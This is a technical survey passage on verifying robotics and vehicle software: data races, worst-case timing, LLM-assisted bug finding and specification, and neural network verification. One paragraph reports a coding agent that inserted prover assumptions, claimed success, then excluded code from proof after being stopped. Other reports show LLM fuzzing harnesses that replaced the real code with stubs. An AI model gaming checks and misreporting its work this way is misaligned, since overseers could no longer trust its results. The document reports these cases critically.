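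*RacerF* (Dacík and Vojnar, 2025) is a plug-in for Frama-C that combines lockset analysis with an analysis of which threads can be active together. It came second in a data-race category of the 2025 software verification competition, with only four false positives, but it gives no formal guarantee. Astrée, which does give one, covers every possible interleaving of the threads and reports all potential data races, according to *Finding All Potential Run-Time Errors and Data Races in Automotive Software* (2017). However, Holter, Saan and colleagues (2025), in *Sound Static Data Race Verification for C*, found both superficial and fundamental obstacles that keep the leading sound verifiers from correctly analysing real C programs.

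ROS 2 makes the task harder because programmers usually don't create threads. They register callbacks with an executor, which decides when each one runs. The default executor has one thread and runs callbacks one after another, so the two callbacks above can't race. A multi-threaded executor can run them in parallel, as the robot maker Hello Robot explains in its documentation, unless the programmer has put them in the same "mutually exclusive" callback group. The programmer may choose the executor in a different file from the callbacks, or even in a launch file.

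A general race detector that looks for thread-creating calls finds none in the robot's own code. It misses the race if it treats the callbacks as sequential, and it raises false alarms on every program with a single-threaded executor if it assumes that all callbacks can run together. To do better, it needs a model of the executor and its callback groups. Astrée has comparable models for the standard operating systems of cars and aircraft, so it can analyse their tasks automatically. In ROS, *ROSCallBaX* (2025) addresses part of the problem by checking for inconsistencies in how developers configure callback execution.

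### The longest path through a program

A correct braking command is useless if it arrives too late. Static timing analysis computes an upper bound on how long a piece of code can take, its worst-case execution time. Suppose a callback handles up to ten obstacles, and an analysis of the processor has given these maximum times for each part:

```
read_scan()                        # 20 µs
for each obstacle (at most 10):
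    measure_distance()             # 2 µs
    if near: predict_path()        # 50 µs
    else: store_position()         # 5 µs
send_command()                     # 10 µs
```

With ten obstacles there are already 1,024 paths, because each obstacle can be near or far. Instead of examining every path, the analyser asks how often each block can run. Let m, p and s be the number of times the program measures a distance, predicts a path and stores a position. Ignoring the loop's own overhead, the total time is at most 20 + 2m + 50p + 5s + 10. The control flow gives two constraints:

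- m ≤ 10, because the loop handles at most ten obstacles
- p + s = m, because each measurement leads to exactly one of the two branches

The analyser maximises the total under these constraints, a standard problem called integer linear programming. The maximum is 550 µs, at m = 10, p = 10 and s = 0. If the engineer knows that at most three obstacles can be near, adding the constraint p ≤ 3 lowers the bound to 235 µs. A wrong constraint would make the bound wrong. The analyser can often find loop limits with a range analysis, but when it can't, someone has to supply them.

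AbsInt's tool aiT analyzes the compiled program instead of the source code, because the compiler decides which instructions run. Airbus's A380 flight-control software was an early application, and NASA used aiT when it investigated unintended acceleration in Toyota cars.

### From one callback to a chain

A callback's response time is its execution time without interruption plus the time it spends waiting. On a single core where urgent threads interrupt less urgent ones, the classic method adds up the interruptions. Suppose a braking thread needs 4 ms, and a more urgent sensor thread needs 2 ms every 5 ms. The braking thread's response time R must satisfy R = 4 + 2⌈R/5⌉, where ⌈R/5⌉ is R/5 rounded up. Substituting 4 for R on the right-hand side gives 6, substituting 6 gives 8, and substituting 8 gives 8 again, so the braking thread finishes within 8 ms.

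ROS 2 adds a second layer of waiting inside the thread. The single-threaded executor generally collects the callbacks that are ready, runs each of them once, and only then checks for new messages. Those checks are called polling points. Suppose one executor runs a chain of two callbacks, a filter that needs 10 ms and a brake callback that needs 5 ms. It also runs a logging callback that needs 30 ms and always has new messages. In the worst case, a sensor message arrives just after a polling point:

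| Round | Callbacks that run | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | logging | 30 ms |
| 2 | filter, then logging | 40 ms |
| 3 | logging, then brake | 35 ms |

The brake callback finishes after 105 ms, although the chain needs only 15 ms of computing. The callback can't run in the second round because the filter's message arrives after that round's polling point. A response-time analysis derives bounds on the finishing time that hold for all possible arrival times. In this example, the engineer would also see from the analysis that moving the logging callback to another executor could greatly reduce the delay.

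This reasoning does not hold when an executor runs several threads in parallel. *Timing Analysis and Priority-driven Enhancements of ROS 2 Multi-threaded Executors* (2024) explains that threads reach their polling points at different times and that callbacks are distributed among them unpredictably, and it develops a separate analysis for this case. According to *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026), later research found configurations in which a callback on a multi-threaded executor can starve because other callbacks keep it from running. Two earlier response-time analyses had overlooked these cases, which shows that a mathematical bound is unreliable if its model of the executor is incomplete.

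The model also has to match the installed version of the executor. *Pattern-Based Verification of ROS 2 Nodes using UPPAAL*, by Dust, Gu and colleagues, models all versions of the single-threaded executor and finds differences in how they schedule callbacks. Autoware's developers announced in *Agnocast & Callback Isolated Executor* that they are adopting a different executor, which leaves more of the scheduling to the operating system. Timing bounds for the standard executors will not automatically apply to it.

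### Caches, cores and graphics processors

All these calculations start from the time each block of code needs, which is hard to bound on fast hardware. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Suppose a read takes 4 processor cycles if the data is in the cache and 200 if it is not. If a program makes 1,000 reads, all from the cache, they take 4,000 cycles. If the analyser can prove that 900 of these reads are fast but can't prove it for the other 100, it has to allow for 900 × 4 + 100 × 200 = 23,600 cycles. This bound is correct but almost six times the real time. On some processors, a fast read can make the whole program slower by changing the order of later operations, so the analyser can't always assume that a slow read is the worst case.

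On a multicore chip, programs on different cores often share a cache and the connection to main memory. A camera driver on one core can push the brake program's data out of the shared cache or make it wait for memory. The bound on the brake program's running time then depends on everything else that runs on the chip. Engineers can reserve parts of the cache and limit each core's memory traffic, which makes the interference easier to bound but reduces the chip's performance somewhat.

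Timing is even harder to analyze on graphics processors, which run many of the neural networks used for perception. Their makers publish few details about how they schedule work, and an urgent job may have to wait for a long one to finish. Researchers have built a ROS 2 server that receives all requests for such a processor and grants them by priority. Analysts can then bound the waiting time if they know the longest each job can take.

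That time usually comes from measurement. Hybrid tools such as AbsInt's TimeWeaver do something similar for ordinary processors. They measure how long short pieces of code take on the real chip and use static analysis to find the longest path through them. If the measurements never include the slowest case for some piece, the program can run longer than the calculated limit.

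## Language models in the analysis of vehicle and drone code

The tools described so far compare code with something a person wrote down, such as a rule, a list of units or a contract. For many bugs, such as the wrong message name in Autoware, no such statement exists. A large language model can often guess a function's purpose from names, comments and similar code elsewhere, then point out where the code seems to depart from it.

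A language model's findings are not guaranteed to be correct. The model may overlook a function, misread a condition or describe a problem that doesn't exist, and a second run may give a different answer. If it reports nothing, the code may still contain errors. Its reports therefore need to be checked by tests or by people. Alternatively, the model can propose a step in a proof for a sound verifier to check.

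### A waypoint the drone never reaches

Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)Possible*, give an example from PX4, where the altitude of a waypoint can be relative to the drone's home position. In simplified notation:

```
when the mission changes or the drone reaches a waypoint:
    target = home_altitude + waypoint_altitude
    fly_to(target)

every cycle:
    expected = home_altitude + waypoint_altitude
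    if abs(expected - altitude) < tolerance: waypoint_reached = true
```

Suppose home is 100 m above sea level and the next waypoint is 50 m above home, so the drone flies to 150 m. If the operator changes the home altitude to 120 m during the flight, the drone still flies to 150 m, but the check for whether it has reached the waypoint now uses 170 m. PX4 recalculates the target altitude only after this check passes, which never happens, so the drone stays where it is and doesn't continue the mission.

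Each calculation is correct by itself, nothing overflows, and the units agree. The flaw is that nobody stated in the code that the two results should be equal.

Liang and colleagues gave this code to four language models, three times each. Given a short extract with only the relevant parts, GPT-5.4 found the flaw every time, and the smaller models sometimes found part of it. Given the complete source files, no model found the flaw, and the models reported simpler problems such as integer overflow instead.

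### Impossible Mission Finder

The team therefore built a system, Impossible Mission Finder, that prepares such extracts automatically and tests what the model makes of them. It works in four steps:

1. CodeQL traces what each MAVLink command can affect, starting where the autopilot receives the command. When PX4 publishes a value on a topic, the trace continues at every subscriber to that topic, a connection that CodeQL doesn't make by itself. The code along the trace is called a slice.
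2. A language model, the auditor, reads the slices and proposes flaws. It can also open other files, or ask for the code that two commands both affect.
3. A second agent writes a test for each proposed flaw and runs it in a simulator. The test sends commands over MAVLink, as a ground station would.
4. Another model reads the flight log and judges whether the predicted misbehaviour occurred.

Only the first two steps are static analysis. The table shows how many proposals survived each stage for PX4 and ArduPilot together.

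| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Proposed by the auditor | 428 |
| Testable in the simulator | 193 |
| Reported after the log check | 147 |
| Judged real by two human experts | 107 |
| Distinct flaws | 105 |

The largest cut removed 235 proposals, regardless of whether they were correct, because they involved hardware that the simulator lacks, such as camera mounts and winches. Of the 147 reports, 27% were false alarms. Some treated a permitted special value as an invalid input, and others overlooked a check elsewhere in the code. The figure of 105 is based on the two experts' judgement, since the study reports no confirmation from the developers of PX4 or ArduPilot.

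The system also misses real flaws. In a replay of 25 flights with confirmed flaws, the log-reading model missed six. It had caught all of these flaws the first time, so the test probably understates how many it misses. Telling the model which flaw was proposed reduced false alarms on 25 normal logs from 11 to 3.

More than half of the flaws, 57, involve how the software handles inputs. For example, PX4 accepts a circular flight boundary with a negative radius, and ArduPilot can turn a negative number of servo movements into a very large one. A rule checker could find some of these if someone wrote the rules. Another 29 are inconsistencies between parts of the program, like the home-altitude flaw, and are much harder to anticipate in a rule. Similarly, PX4 checks a mission against the no-fly zones that exist when the mission starts, but doesn't reliably check again if the operator adds a zone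 later.

Liang and colleagues ran the auditor with and without slices on five groups of commands that had already caused bug reports. On PX4 it proposed 28 flaws with slices and 17 without, and on ArduPilot 23 and 22. They attribute the larger increase on PX4 to how the two autopilots pass data. PX4 sends data through topics, where a model that reads one file at a time tends to lose track of it, while ArduPilot mostly uses direct function calls. This is plausible, but without a check of how many proposed flaws were real, many of the extra 11 on PX4 could be false alarms.

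### LLMSec-AV on Autoware

*LLMSec-AV* compares language models with conventional tools. Haque and colleagues began with a list of 18 weakness classes. Eleven are general weaknesses that matter more in a vehicle, such as data races and division by zero. The other seven are specific to driving, including a missing check for NaN and a failure to detect outdated sensor data.

According to the study, six of the 18 classes can't be expressed as static rules, because no pattern in the syntax tree separates safe code from unsafe code. This is too pessimistic for at least one of the six, because tools such as Phys and PhysFrame partly detect confusion of units and coordinate frames.

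The researchers selected 161 functions from one version of Autoware and searched 7,561 later changes for fixes. They counted a line as a weakness if a developer had later repaired it, which gave 46 known locations. A tool's report counted as a hit if it fell within ten lines of one of these locations. The researchers tested two language models, Codestral and gpt-oss, with several kinds of prompt, and compared them with Cppcheck, CodeQL, Semgrep and the Clang compiler's analyser. They also wrote extra rules for CodeQL and Semgrep.

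| Tool | Reports | Known locations found | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral, given the 18 classes | 351 | 76% | 38% |
| Codestral, unaided | 259 | 70% | 33% |
| gpt-oss, given the 18 classes | 97 | 43% | 14% |
| gpt-oss, unaided | 89 | 22% | 8% |
| Cppcheck | 1,301 | 2% (one location) | 5% |
| CodeQL, extra rules | 692 | 0% | 6% |
| Semgrep, extra rules | 131 | 0% | under 1% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 65 | 0% | 1% |

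The last column matters because a tool that makes many reports will hit some locations by luck. In a 40-line function with the weak line in the middle, 21 of the 40 lines count as hits. To estimate the effect, the researchers kept each tool's number of reports per file and moved the reports to random lines in the functions where the tool had reported something. About half of Codestral's 76% could come from the number of reports alone. The other half is a real effect, since almost none of 2,000 random arrangements did as well. But a hit means only that the model pointed near the right place, and its description may concern a different problem.

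The choice of functions also makes the models look better. The researchers drew 120 functions from those that a keyword filter had linked to the vehicle's motion, then added 41 because they contained a known weakness. Adding these makes the models' reports look more useful than they would be across all 4,673 functions, where weaknesses are presumably rarer, though it doesn't inflate the share of known weaknesses that a model finds. Even on this selection, only about one in seven of Codestral's 351 reports was near a known weakness. Nobody checked whether the rest were false alarms or new discoveries.

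The models also answered questions about each selected function, whereas the conventional tools ran over whole files, and only 77 of their 2,300 alarms fell inside the selected functions. The known weaknesses also exclude any errors that a checker caught before the merge.

The study doesn't discuss whether the models could have seen the fixes during training. The fixes came after the version of Autoware that the models analysed, but they must also be newer than the models' training data to rule this out. If that version dates from around February 2026, when the same group copied Autoware for another study, the fixes are newer than both models, which came out in 2024 and 2025. If the version is older, some of the fixes could have been in the training data.

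The list of 18 classes made little difference to Codestral, which found 32 of the 46 locations without it and 35 with it. The gain for gpt-oss was larger, from 10 to 20, but each result comes from a single run. Adding descriptions of past vulnerabilities to the prompt didn't help either model. Haque and colleagues consider sorting the main benefit of the list, because the share of Codestral's reports with a class label rose from zero to 82%. However, the zero is unsurprising because the unaided model had not been given the labels.

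Both models are small enough to run on a single graphics card and are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so repeating the experiment with one of those would probably find more. It would still need a way to tell which reports are real. The team tried fuzzing, which runs code on many generated inputs and watches for crashes, but it confirmed none of the 187 reports they submitted. For 173 of those reports, the test program did not compile.

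### Tests that never reached the code

A month earlier, the same group had examined this obstacle on a larger scale in *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026). They used static analysis to pick 740 places in Autoware where outside data might influence a safety-relevant decision. They then asked the same two models to write a fuzzing harness for each place. A harness is a small program that sets up the code under test and feeds it the generated inputs. Each model received two kinds of prompt for each place, which produced 2,960 harnesses in total.

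Only 24% of the harnesses compiled at the first attempt. In 80% of the failures, the harness omitted a file it needed or gave the wrong path to one. A function in Autoware may depend on message types generated during the build, several other packages and a running ROS 2 node, and the models rarely handled all of these dependencies correctly. Including the source code and the analyser's findings in the prompt raised gpt-oss's first-attempt rate from 24% to 64%.

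The researchers then sent the compiler's error messages back to the model for up to three rounds of repair. With the fuller prompt, all 740 of gpt-oss's harnesses then compiled, but often because the model had deleted the reference to Autoware and written a stub, a simple stand-in for the missing code. Of the 2,960 harnesses, 652 ran. They produced 37 crashes, all in code the model had written. In one case, the model had rewritten a helper function that smooths the vehicle's speed, and its version crashed.

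The study confirmed no weakness in Autoware, but it provides very little evidence that the code is safe. Most of the harnesses that ran without crashing tested stubs too, and each ran for 60 seconds instead of the planned 600.

Impossible Mission Finder had much more success with its tests, producing a valid, running test within three attempts for 46 of a sample of 50 proposed flaws. It used a stronger model, but the way it connects to the software probably matters as much. Its tests control a complete simulated autopilot from outside through a small set of prewritten Python functions, so they don't have to be compiled against the autopilot's internals. In *LLMSec-AV*, Haque and colleagues recommend a similar approach for Autoware, sending generated messages to a running ROS 2 system.

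### Leaving the verdict to a verifier

A language model can also contribute to a proof without weakening it. Consider this loop:

```
x = 3
repeat up to 1000 times:
    x = x + 7
assert x != 700
```

A range analysis finds that `x` lies between 3 and 7,003. This range includes 700, so the analysis raises a false alarm. A language model may notice that `x` always leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, whereas 700 leaves 0. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, hand such a proposed invariant to a conventional verifier, which tries to answer two questions:

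- Does the invariant hold every time execution reaches the start of the loop?
- Does the assertion hold in every run where the invariant does?

If both answers are yes, the assertion is proved, because the first proof shows that the invariant holds in every run, and the second shows that the assertion holds in every run where the invariant does.

Suppose the model proposes "`x` is always odd" instead. The assertion would follow, because 700 is even, but the first check fails when `x` reaches 10. If the model proposes "`x` is positive", the first check succeeds, but the second fails to prove the assertion because 700 is also positive. A bad proposal wastes time, but it can't make a sound verifier accept a false assertion, however the model arrived at it.

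The measured benefit so far is mostly speed. Wei and colleagues tested a verifier on 866 programs from a software verification competition, averaging 52 lines each. With invariants from GPT-5.2, it settled 681 of them within a minute, including 21 that it couldn't settle alone in that time. With a limit of 500 seconds, the model's help added only one program. The model helped more on a separate set of hard programs. The verifier couldn't settle any of these alone in ten minutes, but it settled 24 with the model's help. In a sample of 50 proposals that ran out of time, 19 only repeated the assertion.

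### Contracts written by models

Larger programs need contracts for their functions as well as invariants for their loops. *A Tale of 1001 LoC* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses alarms from an ordinary analyser to guide the model in deciding which contracts to write. Its example is a function that returns the absolute value of a 32-bit integer. The smallest such integer is −2,147,483,648 and the largest is 2,147,483,647, so negating the smallest one causes an overflow. The analyser raises an alarm at that operation, and the model then proposes requiring the input to be greater than the smallest integer.

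Frama-C's WP plug-in can then prove that the function is safe whenever a caller meets the requirement, and it checks whether each caller does. The check passes for a call with −42 but fails for a call with the smallest integer, which is a real error.

The tool Preguss reduced the number of specifications that people had to write or correct by 81% to 89% on programs of over a thousand lines. It also helped find six confirmed run-time errors in a 1,280-line spacecraft control system.

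A contract can be correct and still be too weak to prove anything useful. *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by making small changes to a program that alter its behaviour. If the altered version still satisfies the contract, the contract is too weak and the model has to try again. With SpecSyn's contracts, WP proved 1,022 of 1,421 target properties, compared with 883 using contracts from OpenAI's coding agent Codex and 510 using those from Preguss, although Preguss did slightly better on targets that concerned only run-time errors. One of the 14 test projects was drone software, with files averaging 1,741 lines. About 98% of the statements SpecSyn wrote for it were correct, but they covered only 42% of what human experts had specified, the lowest share of any project.

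Other verifiers require more detailed specifications, such as VeriFast, which needs a detailed description of how a C program uses memory. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), 23% of the errors in the models' specifications were compilation errors, and another 71% were practical errors that hindered the automatic proof. All of these results are for C, whereas Autoware, PX4 and ArduPilot are written largely in C++.

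### What the verifier doesn't check

A verifier proves that code satisfies its contract. If a model also wrote the contract, someone has to ask whether it is the right one. Zhou, Luo and Xu (2026), in *AutoFraming*, give an example of a function that adds the first two numbers in a list:

```
*out = buf[0]
*out = *out + buf[1]
```

`*out` is the memory location where the caller wants the result. For the list 3, 5, the result should be 8. But if the caller asks for the result in the list's second position, the first line overwrites the 5 with a 3, and the second computes 3 + 3 = 6. Preguss generated a contract for this function that permits such a call, and Frama-C proved every obligation. The proof is valid, but the contract doesn't require that the list and `*out` be separate in memory. Zhou and colleagues derive such requirements from the program's data flow and don't let the model remove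 them. On 84 functions from real systems, 93% of the resulting descriptions of memory use had no errors.

A model asked to complete a proof may also change what needs proving. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, coding agents wrote most of a collection of security software in SPARK, and GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations. At one point, an agent couldn't prove some obligations, so it inserted statements that made the prover assume them, then reported success. After the supervisor banned this, the agent excluded parts of the code from the proof instead. Human review caught the inserted assumptions, and the project continued to rely on review because some code is excluded for legitimate reasons.

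Some errors remained even after GNATprove had proved every obligation. One encryption routine always packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest key size but wrong for the larger ones. GNATprove did not detect this because the obligations covered only run-time errors. Standard test data for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

The guarantee therefore holds only if the model cannot change the program, the property to prove or the list of assumptions. This is easiest to arrange for run-time errors, because the programming language already defines them. Even then, the model may add requirements on a function's inputs. The verifier checks these wherever the program calls the function. But the executor, not the robot's own code, calls a ROS 2 callback when a message arrives, so a requirement that the model adds there, such as one ruling out NaN, goes unchecked. An engineer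 has to find such requirements and make sure that something enforces them while the vehicle is running.

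## Bounding the output of a neural network

The methods described so far analyse instructions, and a trained network has very few of them. In simplified notation, one layer looks like this:

```
for each neuron j:
    sum = bias[j]
    for each input i:
        sum = sum + weight[j][i] * input[i]
    output[j] = max(0, sum)
```

The same loops can recognise cyclists or handwritten digits, depending on the weights.

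Khlaaf and Ryan, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, ran Polyspace Bug Finder on the C and C++ code of YOLO, a network that finds objects in images. The tool reported memory leaks, possible divisions by zero in the training code, and a possible data race between displaying a camera image and processing it. Some of these faults could affect recognition. For example, careless memory handling could make the program load wrong but plausible weights. Even without these faults, YOLO might still overlook a pedestrian.

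An analyser can also take the weights into account if they are constants in the source code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of C code, from single functions to whole networks, for testing ordinary software verifiers on this task. However, simple ranges tend to grow with every layer until they are useless. Most network verifiers therefore skip the C code and work directly on the network's mathematics.

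### Three bounds for a small network

Let f be the network, X a set of inputs and Y the set of acceptable outputs. The verifier checks whether f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. It either proves that it does, finds a counterexample (an input in X whose output is outside Y), or stops without an answer.

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, that both lie in [−1, 1]:

```
y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 - x2)
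```

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, z) from the loop above. It returns positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose y must never exceed 2.5.

If we track only the range of each value, both sums lie in [−2, 2], so each ReLU returns at most 2 and y is at most 4. This bound is too pessimistic because the two sums can't both be 2 at once, since the first reaches 2 only if x2 is 1 and the second only if x2 is −1.

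A better method replaces each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. On [−2, 2], the line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2) gives ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. Adding the two bounds gives:

```
y ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 - x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3
```

The x2 terms cancel, as the shared terms do in a zonotope. This replacement, called a linear relaxation, is enough to prove y ≤ 3.5 but not y ≤ 2.5.

The third method splits each ReLU into its two cases. Within each combination of cases, the network is an ordinary linear formula:

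| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0 | at least 0 | 2·x1 | 2 |
| at least 0 | at most 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| at most 0 | at least 0 | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| at most 0 | at most 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact maximum is 2, so the requirement holds.

### Splitting only where necessary

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs. No method is likely to avoid this growth for every network, because *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete. Even a network with a single hidden layer can encode a logic puzzle, so a fast method for all networks would also solve all such puzzles quickly.

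In practice, many ReLUs don't need splitting. If a neuron's sum lies in [0.3, 1.7], its ReLU returns the sum unchanged, and if the sum lies in [−2, −0.1], the ReLU always returns 0. Splitting is only needed for neurons whose range includes both positive and negative values.

Branch and bound combines splitting with the linear relaxation. In the example, the relaxation gives 3, which is above 2.5, so the verifier splits the first ReLU:

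- If x1 + x2 is at most 0, the first ReLU returns 0, and the relaxation of the second gives y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 ≤ 2. This branch is finished.
- If x1 + x2 is at least 0, the relaxation still gives only y ≤ 3. The verifier splits the second ReLU too, and both cases give at most 2.

This takes three final cases instead of four. In a large network, finishing a branch early can avoid very many cases, since splitting each remaining ReLU would have doubled the number of cases in that branch.

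The best-known tool of this kind is alpha-beta-CROWN. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes it and its competitors. The "alpha" refers to the slopes of the lines that bound each ReLU from below. For any slope α between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least αz, so the tool can adjust the slopes to tighten the bound, using gradient ascent, a close relative of the method that trains networks. A badly chosen slope makes the bound looser but never wrong. The "beta" refers to multipliers that bring the conditions from earlier splits, such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0, into the calculation of the bounds. The tool runs these calculations on a graphics processor.

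If a network has few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges instead. In the example, treating x2 from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1 separately lowers the relaxed bound from 3 to about 2.67, and further splits bring it closer to 2. Splitting works well for five inputs but is usually impractical for an image with thousands of values.

### Reluplex and ACAS Xu

The standard test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It was designed around a table of over 2 GB that maps each situation to an advisory, which is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the table, and together they take up less than 3 MB.

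Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Earlier certification work on the system relied partly on testing it in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

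Katz and colleagues developed the verifier Reluplex for these networks. It treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear inequalities, finds values that satisfy the other constraints. Reluplex then repairs the inconsistent pairs one at a time, and splits a ReLU only after repairing its pair five times. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine all the others.

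The team checked ten properties, including these:

| Situation and requirement | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | proved for 42 networks each | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | proved for one network | 5.4 hours |
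| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | no answer for one network | not given |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | counterexample for one network | 11 hours |

Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst choice when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. The team later decided this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory. The fault was in the requirement, but a verifier can't distinguish a faulty requirement from a faulty network.

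These run times were a large advance, though they look slow now. Reluplex solved each of eight much simpler properties in at most 93 seconds. Given four hours for each property, the commercial solver Gurobi solved three of the eight, and the general-purpose solver Z3 solved none.

### The state of the art in 2026

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers, still includes ACAS Xu. The 2026 benchmark had 186 queries, each pairing a network with a property, and a limit of 116 seconds per query. Three tools settled all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The first 45 queries in the results appear to test the property that took Reluplex 110 hours. PyRAT, a verifier based on abstract interpretation, proved each of these in under three seconds, though on much newer hardware.

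The main track had 3,373 queries about 467 networks. alpha-beta-CROWN came first, settling 94% of the queries. Almost a third of the queries concern tiny networks that classify sentences, and the tool settled all of these, which raised its overall percentage somewhat. It settled 91% of the rest. The table shows some of its results.

| Task | Type of network | Parameters | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|---|
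| ACAS Xu | fully connected | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | image generator and controller | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | convolutional | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 99 of 100 |
| Photographs (VGG16) | convolutional | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | residual | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | binarised | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
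| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network's output is to bound. VGG16 is almost 2,000 times as large as the benchmark's transformers, but some of its queries change only one pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. To make them manageable, the benchmark uses transformers with only two or three layers and simplifies one of the operations. It also excludes queries that a basic method could prove, so the figure of 123 out of 200 describes performance on hard cases.

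The traffic sign networks restrict most of their weights to +1 and −1 to save memory and energy. Their results are discouraging in another way, because no tool proved any of the 45 queries. The tools found counterexamples for 36 and left the other nine unsettled. The queries allowed each pixel's brightness to change by up to 15 levels, though some allowed a change of only one.

The second-place tool, Vibecheck, was built in two months by two researchers at Stony Brook University using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Vibecheck settled 92% of the main track's queries and gave no wrong answers.

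### When verifiers are wrong

Other tools gave wrong answers. A correct answer earned 10 points, and a wrong one lost 150. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, had 955 wrong answers, largely because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and alpha-beta-CROWN had one.

A false counterexample does little harm, because anyone can run the network on it and see that the output is acceptable. A false proof is dangerous, and the competition can detect one only if another tool finds a real counterexample or the benchmark's designers already know the right answer.

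On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, 77 more than alpha-beta-CROWN. This could be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had filtered out almost all queries with counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" would probably have received full marks too. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

SobolBox can give correct answers without proving them. It runs the network on many inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and reports "proved" if none of them breaks the requirement. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are unsound, but SobolBox got full marks for the taxiing aircraft and gave only two wrong answers in the whole main track.

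One remedy is to plant counterexamples that ordinary search methods are unlikely to find. The SoundnessBench benchmark does this, and it exposed alpha-beta-CROWN's one wrong answer and eight of NeuralSAT's. A stronger remedy is to make each tool supply a proof that a much simpler program can check. In the small network, y = 2·x1 when both sums are at least 0. If y were above 2.5 in this case, 2·x1 would be too. But doubling the known limit x1 ≤ 1 gives 2·x1 ≤ 2, a contradiction. The proof for this case only has to record which inequalities to combine and what to multiply them by. The checker does the arithmetic and confirms that the cases cover every possibility.

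Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a proof checker and proved it sound in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. With a checker like this, it matters much less whether a person or a language model wrote the verifier. VNN-COMP doesn't require proof certificates yet, but Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal.

### Pointwise robustness

Engineers can describe X and Y for ACAS Xu in terms of distances, angles and turns. Most research on camera images instead uses a property called pointwise robustness. A classifier is robust at an input x if every input within a chosen distance ε of x gets the same label as x. The distance is usually the largest change to any single value. With ε = 1/255, each colour value in an ordinary digital image may go up or down by one step. X is the set of images within these limits, and Y requires the original label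 to keep the highest score.

Researchers study robustness because of adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong label. A proof of robustness rules out such examples around one particular image.

To rate a whole network, researchers count the test images that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier can prove robustness. This share is the certified accuracy. The competition report gives figures for networks whose training was designed to make such proofs easier:

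| Network and ε | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer in 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. At 2/255, the standard network seems more robust than the wide one, but if every unanswered query turned out to be robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. The last row shows the drawback of training for a larger ε, since the network trained for 8/255 misclassifies more than 40% of ordinary test images.

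### The objection from vehicle safety

Khlaaf and Ryan, who worked at the safety consultancy Adelard, doubt that any of this helps show that a vehicle is safe. They give their full argument in a chapter of *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020).

Part of their argument is that a proof covers only one image and small variations of it, and nobody can list all the images a car will encounter. Proofs for a thousand test images therefore don't establish how the network will respond to a new image, such as the next cyclist the car meets.

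Another objection is that the measure of distance corresponds poorly to what people see. Two images can be the same distance from the original, although one looks identical to the original and the other looks obviously different. The choice of ε is therefore arbitrary.

Pointwise robustness also assumes an unrealistic threat, an attacker who has to keep the changes invisible. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign. Khlaaf and Ryan conclude that they can't identify any claim that pointwise robustness would support in a vehicle's safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use.

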